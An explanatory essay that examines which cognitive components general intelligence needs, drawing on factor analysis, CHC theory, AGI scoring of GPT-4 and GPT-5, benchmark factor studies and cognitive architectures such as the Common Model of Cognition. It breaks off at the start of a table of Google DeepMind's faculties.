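# Which cognitive components general intelligence needs, and whether an incomplete set is enough

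## What counts as a component, and what it means to need one

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of intellectual work rather than just one. Psychologists first used the phrase to describe people, and computer scientists later applied it to machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) now usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in 2026, traces the name to the psychologists' notion. Wang says the research field began in 2006 with an edited book and a workshop of about forty people, who did not agree on what AGI was or how to build it.

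Wang says an AGI should have many cognitive functions, including learning, reasoning, decision making, perceiving, acting and communicating. Such lists are common in psychology and computing. They can be used to check what a machine lacks, but a missing item may or may not matter. Aeroplanes can fly without feathers but not without something to generate lift. Working out which components a mind needs requires careful definitions of "general intelligence", "component" and "necessary".

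### Three meanings of general intelligence

In psychology, "general intelligence" often refers to the general factor, or g, a statistical dimension that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Because g describes how test-takers differ from one another, a researcher cannot extract it from the scores of one person or one machine. The general factor is also not a part of the mind in the way that memory is. Either a single shared mechanism or several working together could produce the pattern in the scores.

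People who discuss AI more often mean breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do and how varied they are. Breadth needs a stated range of problems, and Wang shows how much these ranges differ. Some researchers mean all the problems humans can solve, while others mean all computable problems, which is the range of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Critics sometimes take "general" to mean able to solve any problem at all, but Wang says no AGI project has proposed that aim.

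Learning efficiency measures how little experience a system needs to become competent at a new task. Wang quotes a 2007 definition that comes close to this, in which an AGI has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", but the definition leaves open how much experience is proper. If two systems both become good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, they differ greatly in efficiency but not in breadth.

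Which components matter depends on whether general intelligence means having many skills or learning new ones efficiently. A machine with ten thousand fixed skills that never acquires another has breadth, and being unable to store new memories may have little effect on the tasks it already does. But the same inability nearly disqualifies it if general intelligence means learning efficiently.

### Functions and mechanisms

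From here on, a component is a cognitive capacity identified by what it does, such as storing new memories or testing hypotheses, regardless of the mechanism. The best-known version of the distinction between what a system does and how it does it comes from Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

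The top level, which Marr calls computational, covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the total, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr takes these constraints to define addition. The middle level covers representation and algorithm. The register might hold its numbers as Arabic numerals and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it might work in binary. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm that the register carries out with wires and transistors.

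The levels constrain one another only loosely, so one function can have many mechanisms. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper with four levels instead of three, gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory computes it step by step, while one with a laser and photographic plates can compute the same transform optically, in parallel.

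Brains seem to vary in this way too. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes a comparison of native Chinese and native English speakers, who did simple arithmetic with the same numerals equally well but with markedly different patterns of brain activity. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* recounts a brain-imaging study that found four patterns of activation among equally able readers as they read words aloud. Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for cases where different structures produce the same output. Activation maps are indirect evidence, and they don't settle whether the groups followed different algorithms or the same one in different places. But they do make it risky to infer that a system lacks a function because it lacks the usual machinery.

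Mechanisms still matter because, as Marr points out, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when a task pushes them to their limits or gives them too little information. Two systems that appear to share a component on ordinary problems may behave differently on hard ones.

Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that the three-level scheme fits a device like a cash register better than it fits a mind. The scheme treats a problem as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks for a fixed procedure, whereas a person may handle the same problem differently after learning something. This is a good reason not to expect a single algorithm behind each item on a list. It also means that anyone describing a capacity such as learning has to count the system's history among its inputs. But we can still separate what a system does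 from how it does it, and Wang and colleagues insist on doing so. They want intelligence described first by its function, without assumptions about the medium, and only then as it is realised in humans, computers or animals.

### Models and harnesses

Much of the current argument about missing components concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights in stages. In the first and longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in enormous quantities of text. Later stages adjust the weights further, for instance to make the model follow instructions. To produce an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program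 picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

This origin affects what such a model can do. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to these systems and reports an experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. A plain yes or no to whether GPT-4 could count would hide this difference, so a claim that a system has a component should include the range of inputs over which it holds.

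People usually use a model with a harness, which some papers call a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed after training, so a model alone carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. A harness can run a program that the model has written and return the result. It can also save notes to a file and show them to the model a week later. The model and harness together can therefore keep new information across conversations, at least whatever went into the notes. So the claim that "the AI" has no long-term memory may be true of the model alone but false of the model with its harness.

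### Four claims in the word "necessary"

In the plainest sense, X is necessary for Y when there is no Y without X. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, starts from the fact that air is necessary for human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* warns that the terms are systematically ambiguous. In debates about intelligence, people use "necessary" to make at least four different claims.

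A component may be necessary by definition. If a definition of AGI includes learning from experience, a machine that cannot learn from experience is not an AGI, however much else it can do. Experiments cannot refute such a claim, so anyone who disagrees with it has to dispute the definition.

A much stronger claim is that any physical system would need the component. Only a few such claims have been proved. Suppose the task is to report at noon which of two lights flashed at nine. If the system and its surroundings were in exactly the same condition at noon whichever light had flashed, the system would respond in the same way, or with the same odds, and could do no better than guess. So any system that reliably succeeds, whether a brain, a computer or clockwork, depends on some record of which light flashed that lasts until noon. The record need not be in a separate memory store, or even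 inside the system; it could be a pencil mark on the wall.

Other components are necessary only for systems built like humans. A person multiplying two six-digit numbers has to write down the intermediate results or rehearse them, because human short-term memory holds only a few items at once. A pocket calculator can do the same multiplication without rehearsal. Wang and colleagues complain that cognitive science has mostly stopped distinguishing what is universal in cognitive systems from what is specific to humans, a distinction they say AGI researchers need.

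Finally, a component may be necessary only for some tasks. Telling red from green is necessary for sorting tomatoes by colour but not for proving theorems.

These claims can combine. Stated carefully, a component is necessary when no system of a stated kind can do a stated range of tasks without it. Such a claim is hard to establish for all physical systems, and easier for systems built like a human, though the narrower claim is less informative about machines.

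Kyambadde's (2023) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that qualitative states, meaning felt experiences such as touch, hunger or joy, are integral to the autonomy that cognitive agents show in solving problems. It also argues that AGI research should not ignore them. These claims are conditional on wanting intelligence that works like the natural kind. Kyambadde wants machines to replicate the role that felt states play in giving meaning to mental computation and in controlling action, by means that a computer could use. The component is therefore the role, and human feeling is one mechanism for it, so the thesis does not claim that a machine must feel to be generally intelligent. Showing that every capable machine needs the role would require a further argument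 that no other design could do the same tasks.

### Sufficient sets and partial sets

A set of components is sufficient if together they make a stated range of tasks possible. It is partial if it lacks at least one component on a given list. A set can therefore be partial and still be sufficient for those tasks.

Suppose any two of three components, A, B and C, are enough for a range of tasks. A navigator fixing a ship's position with a lighthouse (A), a church tower (B) and a headland (C) in view is in this situation. A compass bearing to one landmark puts the ship somewhere along a line on the chart, and a bearing to another gives a second line, which crosses the first at the ship's position. No particular landmark is necessary, because the navigator can use the other two, but one landmark alone is not enough.

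If the ship moves to a spot where the tower and the headland line up, their bearings give the same line on the chart, so B and C together no longer fix the position. A is then necessary, though still not enough alone.

| Bearings available | Landmarks spread out | B and C in line with the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Any one alone | Not enough | Not enough |
| A and B | Enough | Enough |
| A and C | Enough | Enough |
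| B and C | Enough | Not enough |
| A, B and C | Enough | Enough |

A component is necessary when it belongs to every sufficient set. If {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C} are each sufficient, no component is necessary, because none belongs to all three. If {B,C} is not sufficient, A becomes necessary because both remaining sets contain it. A itself is the same in both cases, but B and C are no longer enough without it. For a mind or a machine, whether the other components are enough may change when the tasks get harder or the kind of system is different.

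The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed, as Strevens (2007) restates the theory, that a cause is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an INUS condition for short. A, B and C in the first case each fit this description. Each landmark is useless alone but necessary to any pair that includes it, and no particular pair is necessary because another would also work.

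This complicates tests that work by removal. In the first case, removing A from a system that has all three components changes nothing, but removing it from a system that has only A and B makes performance collapse. Brain researchers had a similar problem with lesion studies, which link damage in one place to a lost ability. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, they long regarded these studies as the gold standard for showing that a region is necessary, but degeneracy forced them to revise that view. *Modules and brain mapping* (2011) describes two patients, each with damage to one of two pathways on the left side of the brain, who could still read normally, and a third, with damage to both, who could not. Three patients are not many, and brain regions are mechanisms rather than components in the present sense, but the same logic applies to components.

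Suppose two brain areas each have a 20% chance of damage, independently of each other. If a task needs both areas, the chance of a deficit is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%. If either area is enough, the chance is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A researcher who studies only patients with damage to just one of the areas would find a deficit in every patient in the first case and in none in the second. In the second case, the researcher might wrongly conclude that neither area is involved in the task. *Modules and brain mapping* therefore calls for studies that compare patients with different combinations of lesions.

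### Why a list of abilities leaves the question open

A list of human abilities A, B and C does not show which combinations of them are sufficient for general intelligence. Assume that all three together are enough, that having none is not, and that adding a component never makes a sufficient combination insufficient. There are then eighteen possible patterns of which combinations suffice. A is necessary in five of them, and no component is necessary in eight. All three are necessary in only one, and anyone who declares a machine unintelligent because one item is missing assumes that pattern. With four components, there are 166 possible patterns. These counts do not indicate which pattern is likely.

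Nearly all healthy people have every ability on the usual lists to some degree, so studying them does little to show which abilities general intelligence needs. Systems that have some of the abilities without the others, such as patients with brain damage or machines, are more informative. Another way to show that an ability is needed is to argue from the task itself, as in the argument about the two lights. Wang and colleagues ask for this kind of argument when they say that AGI research needs cognitive science to provide claims about what all intelligent systems should do, with reasons, and not only reports of what humans do.

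## Components found by human intelligence tests

The best-known lists of human abilities come from the test scores of healthy people. Psychologists give many people many tests, see which scores rise and fall together, and infer a smaller number of abilities behind them. In October 2025, a group of mostly AI researchers turned one such list into a scoring scheme for AGI. What these statistical methods can find determines whether a zero on that scheme means a machine lacks an ability it needs.

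### How factor analysis turns scores into abilities

Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, mental rotation (judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles) and jigsaw puzzles. The correlation between two tests is 1 when the scores rise together in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises. Imagine these results:

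| | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rotation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Jigsaws | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

Correlations between human ability tests are all positive, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation at about 0.45 to 0.50 in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

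Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the table. In one solution, each person's vocabulary score is the sum of three independent parts. The first part also contributes to the other three tests, the second contributes only to the two verbal tests, and the third affects vocabulary alone and includes luck on the day. The scores are scaled so that each test has a variance (a measure of how far people's scores spread) of 1. For vocabulary, the three parts contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of this variance. The correlation between two tests then equals the variance they share. Vocabulary and reading share the first two parts, so their correlation is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Vocabulary and rotation share only the first, so their correlation is 0.4. The same split for the other tests reproduces the rest of the table.

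The general factor contributes to all four tests and accounts for 40% of the variance. The researcher names the other two factors "verbal" and "spatial" after looking at what the tests in each group have in common. The result also depends on which tests people took. Without the rotation and jigsaw tests, only a single correlation of 0.7 would remain, and the researcher could not use it to separate verbal ability from general ability.

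Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. In this example, that sum weights the four scores equally and accounts for 62.5% of the total variance. This is higher than the 40% from factor analysis because the component also includes some of the variance that factor analysis assigns to the narrower factors and to single tests. Comparing percentages from the two methods is therefore misleading.

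### The three levels of CHC theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, applies this approach to about a century of test results. In his 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies, Carroll arranged abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the base (summarised in Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

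Finding the next letter in the sequence A, C, E, G draws on induction, which is a narrow ability. Induction belongs with other kinds of reasoning under fluid reasoning, the broad ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The current version of the theory has about sixteen broad abilities, according to Ilić and Gignac. Besides fluid reasoning, the ones that psychologists study most are:

- comprehension-knowledge, which vocabulary tests measure
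- short-term memory, as in repeating a string of digits
- visual processing, as in mental rotation
- quantitative knowledge
- processing speed
- reading and writing

The statistical evidence for a general factor, g, is strong. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from separately built sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and other work in which g predicted education, job performance and health. But CHC theory and the tests no longer develop independently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests moved towards CHC designs in the late 1990s and 2000s. A test designed to measure the CHC abilities is likely to find them, so agreement among recent tests is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

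### A score for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as an AGI if it matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work on CHC theory the paper cites. They derive ten components from the theory's broad abilities and weight each at 10% to reward breadth, though they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree.

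They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
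| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
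| Speed | Compare two numbers as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the thirty points that separate the models came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing, and another thirteen came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, or any of the four points available for not inventing facts. The authors warn that a total score can hide such crippling gaps, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

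The scores depend partly on judgement because the scheme describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Graders use the best tests available, so two graders could reach different totals for the same system.

The authors leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They apply this distinction inconsistently. Vision and hearing together make up 20% of the score, and one speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in twenty seconds, where a person's hand would limit the score as much as their mind would.

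The table also covers only one system from 2023 and one from 2025, so it doesn't show what later models lack. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) still used the GPT-5 figures as its scores for a frontier model.

### From differences between people to parts of a mind

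Factor analysis finds dimensions on which people differ, whereas a claim about missing components is about what a mind must have. These dimensions and the required components can fail to match in several ways.

An ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no factor. For example, healthy adults all know that a cup still exists after someone shuts it in a cupboard. If they all get full marks on a test of this, the scores have no spread, and their correlation with any other test is undefined because the formula divides by the spread. Test designers also have little use for such items because they don't tell people apart. Factor analysis is therefore least able to find the capacities that no healthy person lacks, even though these may well be indispensable. Krakauer describes the same problem with AI, where a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) contributes nothing to a factor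 analysis once the leading models all score near the maximum.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including questions that nearly every adult can answer, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. But they took their main headings from CHC theory, so they could still miss a capacity that everyone has if it fits under none of those headings.

Conversely, people differ in some abilities that general intelligence does not require. Reading and writing form a broad ability in CHC theory, yet people reasoned, planned and taught one another long before anyone invented writing. An adult blind from birth would lose ten points for visual processing and probably some of the four for visual working memory, but that is no reason to doubt the person's general intelligence. Using a well-educated adult, who can read, as the standard makes reading necessary by definition,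 but it doesn't show that a mind without reading would be unable to do a wide range of intellectual work.

Differences between people may also reveal little about how any one mind works. Among cars, for example, acceleration, braking and seat comfort probably correlate, because expensive cars tend to be better at all three. A factor analysis would find a general factor that closely followed price. Price helps to explain why the cars differ, but it is not a component of any car, and the engine and the brakes are still separate parts.

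Even a strong general factor need not come from anything that all the tests have in common. Go back to the four tests and suppose that each one draws on ten small mental processes. The processes are independent of one another, people vary equally in all of them, and a test score is the sum of its ten. The correlation between two tests is then the number of processes they share, divided by ten. Eighteen processes are enough to reproduce the earlier table:

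| Number of processes | Vocabulary | Reading | Rotation | Jigsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 3 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 1 | ✓ | | | |
| 1 | | ✓ | | |
| 1 | | | ✓ | |
| 1 | | | | ✓ |

Vocabulary and reading share 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 processes, so they correlate at 0.7. Vocabulary and rotation share 2 + 2 = 4, so they correlate at 0.4. Because the correlations match the earlier ones exactly, factor analysis will extract the same general factor, which again accounts for 40% of the variance, even though no process is used in all four tests.

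Godfrey Thomson made an argument of this type against Spearman in 1916. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published the best-known modern version, process overlap theory, in 2016. It explains g by the overlap between the processes that different tests use. Krakauer classes it with theories in which g is a statistical regularity but is not caused by a single ability. In another of these theories, mutualism, abilities become correlated because they help one another grow during childhood. The example shows that a table of correlations can't rule out process overlap theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is right.

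### The case for testing simple abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues have a defence that doesn't rely on factor analysis. They argue that complex benchmarks let a system use its strengths to get round its weaknesses, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a language model that stores nothing can still answer questions about a long document or codebase if the user puts all of it into the context window (the text the model can take in at once) each time. Similarly, web search can make up for unreliable recall of facts. A high score on the complex task would then suggest an ability that the model doesn't have, while a simple test, such as asking the next day for the gist of a story, would reveal the weakness.

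This is a good reason to prefer simple tests for finding absent components, but not to think those components are necessary. If a model does a task well without a component, the task did not require it. The paper also claims that long context windows are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test this claim because it covers a specific range of tasks, and if it held for every workaround, stored memories would be necessary for those tasks. But the scores of zero don't establish the claim.

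Simple tests can mislead too, because they rely on the test-taker working roughly as a person does. Repeating a string of digits is hard for people because they can no longer see or hear the digits when they answer. A language model usually still has the digits in its input, so the test is closer to copying than to remembering. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this may only show that they can find information in their input, not that they can hold it in mind as a person with the same score can.

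### Common factors in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have also run factor analyses on language models, using benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac took 591 models from a public repository and grouped twelve tests under four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The data fitted a strong general factor and one weaker factor that combined reading with knowledge, rather than the four separate abilities.

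Three other studies have found a similar pattern. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyses models that had been through only the first stage of training. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers a broader set of models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses newer and harder benchmarks.

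| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance in first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | nearly 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | from 2023 onwards | Principal components | about 50% |

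The results do not all agree. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and cautions that the outcome depends on which tasks are included.

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac give two plausible reasons why the general factor they found was stronger. Their tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without tiring, and this length reduces the random error that weakens correlations. Their tests were also less varied than a full human battery, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

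The general factor may partly reflect a model's size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses largely reflects model scale, much as the general factor in the car park reflected price. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models with the same training recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The link is looser across families. In Ilić and Gignac's analysis, the number of weights in a model accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor, so differences in training data and methods probably matter too.

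Differences in release date inflate the correlations further. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, as Epoch AI notes, so any sample that spans many years will show strong correlations between benchmarks. When Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it.

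Epoch AI offers two explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The second component in the data slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from models such as GPT-5. This difference seems to reflect Anthropic's priorities, though the component was only borderline significant.

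Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up as models specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish a decline. The negative correlations that Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities beyond the general one are also weaker evidence than they appear. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. But that component weighted the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero, and scores above zero on some benchmarks must be offset by scores below zero on others. With equal variances, the mean correlation would have to be −0.25 regardless of the models'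 abilities. The pairs that still rose together are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

If models' benchmark scores share a common factor, a model's result on one benchmark helps to predict its results on others. This doesn't show that the models have reached a human level, since psychologists have also found general factors in dogs and deer. Nor can it show whether models need a component that all of them lack. If every model in a sample scores zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did, the scores don't vary, so storage cannot appear as a factor, no matter how much it would help the models.

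## Components found by theories of how minds work

Factor analysis misses any capacity that everyone has to the same degree. Researchers who build theories of the mind instead ask what a system must contain to do what people do, such as follow a story or plan a journey. Many test their answers by writing a program. Their lists can include capacities that no healthy person lacks, but they usually describe only a humanlike mind.

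### Symbols as the necessary ingredient

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a mark on paper or a set of charges in a chip. Symbols combine into structures called expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. For example, an entry in a phone's contact list designates another phone, because the first phone can use the entry to make the other one ring. The system can also interpret an expression by carrying out a process that the expression designates, as a computer does when it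 runs a stored program. Newell and Simon also require, among other things, that any symbol can designate any expression and that expressions last until something changes them. They acknowledge that an ordinary general-purpose computer comes very close to fitting this description.

They use "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised further to show general intelligence. They use "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

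Newell and Simon's sufficiency claim is therefore only that someone could organise a big enough symbol system into an intelligent machine, not that every symbol system, such as a computer that runs a payroll, is intelligent. They don't say what that organisation would be, which is what a list of components tries to describe.

The claim of necessity covers every physical system. Newell and Simon offered it as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, but it is hard to test. An intelligent language model would support the hypothesis only if its own activity included something that works like expressions, which it can store, take apart and recombine. Running on an ordinary computer is not enough, because a weather simulation also runs on one and nobody concludes that the atmosphere is a symbol system. An intelligent model without anything like these expressions would refute the hypothesis,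 but a defender could always reply that researchers had not analyzed the model thoroughly enough to find them.

### Newell's criteria for a mind

Newell later became frustrated that psychologists explained experiments one at a time and lost sight of the whole mind. In 1980 and again in 1990 he published a list of thirteen criteria, with slight differences between the two. Nine of the first twelve on the 1980 list are things that a mind has to achieve:

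- behave as an almost arbitrary function of its environment
- operate in real time
- adapt its behaviour effectively to its needs
- use vast amounts of knowledge
- cope with errors and the unexpected
- use symbols and abstractions
- use natural language
- have self-awareness and a sense of self
- learn from its environment

The other three concern how a mind comes to exist. It must acquire its abilities through development, arise through evolution and be realisable in a brain.

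Newell wanted theorists to check whether a person built as their theory described could function at all. Suppose a theory of short-term memory correctly predicts which words people recall from a list in the laboratory, but also implies that readers cannot keep track of who is doing what in a story. The theory must be wrong, because readers do this every day. Theorists who argue this way start from the task, so they can identify a capacity that all healthy people share.

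Some items on the list have no such argument to support them. Newell included self-awareness while admitting that its function was not evident. Using symbols is closer to a mechanism than a function, and including it makes the 1975 hypothesis a requirement. Evolution and realisation in a brain are requirements for a theory of human minds, but a machine could fail both without being any less able.

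### The Common Model of Cognition

Newell also called for unified theories that would cover all of human thought. A program that embodies one is a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of memories and processes that can use different knowledge for different tasks. In *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research*, Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird cite a count of nearly fifty active architectures. They had helped to develop ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, and they noticed that the designs were converging. In 2017 they published a consensus version, now called the Common Model of Cognition.

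*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Common Model works. Working memory, at the centre, holds the current situation and goals. Perception supplies information to it, and motor control carries out movements. Declarative long-term memory holds facts, and procedural long-term memory holds knowledge of which action to take when. Learning mechanisms update both long-term memories automatically as the system works.

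The modules interact through a repeating cycle. In each cycle, procedural memory selects a single action based on the contents of working memory, and the action changes those contents. Each of the other modules has a buffer, a reserved area of working memory that holds requests from procedural memory and the module's results.

Laird and colleagues use the example of a one-armed robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator. Suppose its working memory holds the goal and the facts that a dish is on the counter and the refrigerator door is closed. Procedural memory selects the action of opening the door and puts a command in the motor buffer. The arm moves, perception registers that the door is open, and on a later cycle procedural memory selects fetching the dish. If the robot needs to know which shelf to use, it can use a cycle to request that fact from declarative memory.

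Laird and colleagues call this step-by-step process reasoning. The Common Model has no reasoning module because its other modules produce reasoning by working together. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, make reasoning a tenth of their AGI score. Because an item on one list can be a product of several items on another, counting the items that two lists share can be misleading.

The 2025 proposal treats metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking, in a similar way. The robot closes the door after storing each dish and immediately opens it again for the next. When an instructor tells it to do better, it recalls what it did, notices the wasted movement, imagines leaving the door open and learns not to close it while dishes remain. It needs no separate module for self-reflection, but it does need three additions to the original model:

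- signals about the state of each module, such as a failed attempt to remember something
- an episodic memory, which stores past events in order
- a way to represent imagined situations without confusing them with the present one

Even Soar, ACT-R and Sigma differ on episodic memory. Soar has a separate store for it, while the other two each get some of the same functions from a single declarative memory.

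The list is still growing. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add a module for emotion and a linked one for metacognitive assessment. The web page for the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium* on the model explains that items are often missing because researchers have not reached consensus on them, not because they are considered unimportant. A capacity's absence from the model is therefore not evidence that a mind can do without it.

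The model was originally called the "standard model of the mind", after the Standard Model of particle physics. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) argues that the analogy fails because psychology has no symmetry laws to make such a model predictive and no agreed level of detail at which to list the parts. For example, a theorist could count memory as one component or divide it into four.

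Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird report that the model accounts for patterns of communication in the brain better than leading neuroscience models, which supports the model as a description of human minds. The convergence of the architectures is weaker evidence, since some of the same researchers worked on several of them and used the human mind as their guide. None of this evidence shows that other kinds of mind need these modules, and the three researchers concede that an AGI with a fundamentally different design is conceivable.

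### Requirements taken from a job

Another way to make a list is to analyse a demanding job. *Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) analyses the air traffic control task of keeping arriving aircraft moving and safely apart. People do this job, so a machine that could learn anything a person can would have to meet its requirements too. For example, the rules can change from one day to the next, so the system has to adapt to a new minimum distance between aircraft almost as soon as someone tells it. Bieger and Thórisson sort the requirements into four groups: learning from many kinds of source, building new knowledge on old, flexibility, and an understanding of how the system reaches its decisions. They call the set minimal and say that a true AGI would need more.

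The argument works only for requirements that human controllers also meet. Some requirements on the list are there so that software can be introduced into a control room safely. For example, the user must be able to switch off individual tasks that the system has learned. Human controllers have no such switches, so general intelligence cannot require them.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much broader list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They divide human cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which apply several of the others together.

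| Faculty | What it covers | An ability it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Recognising objects in a scene |
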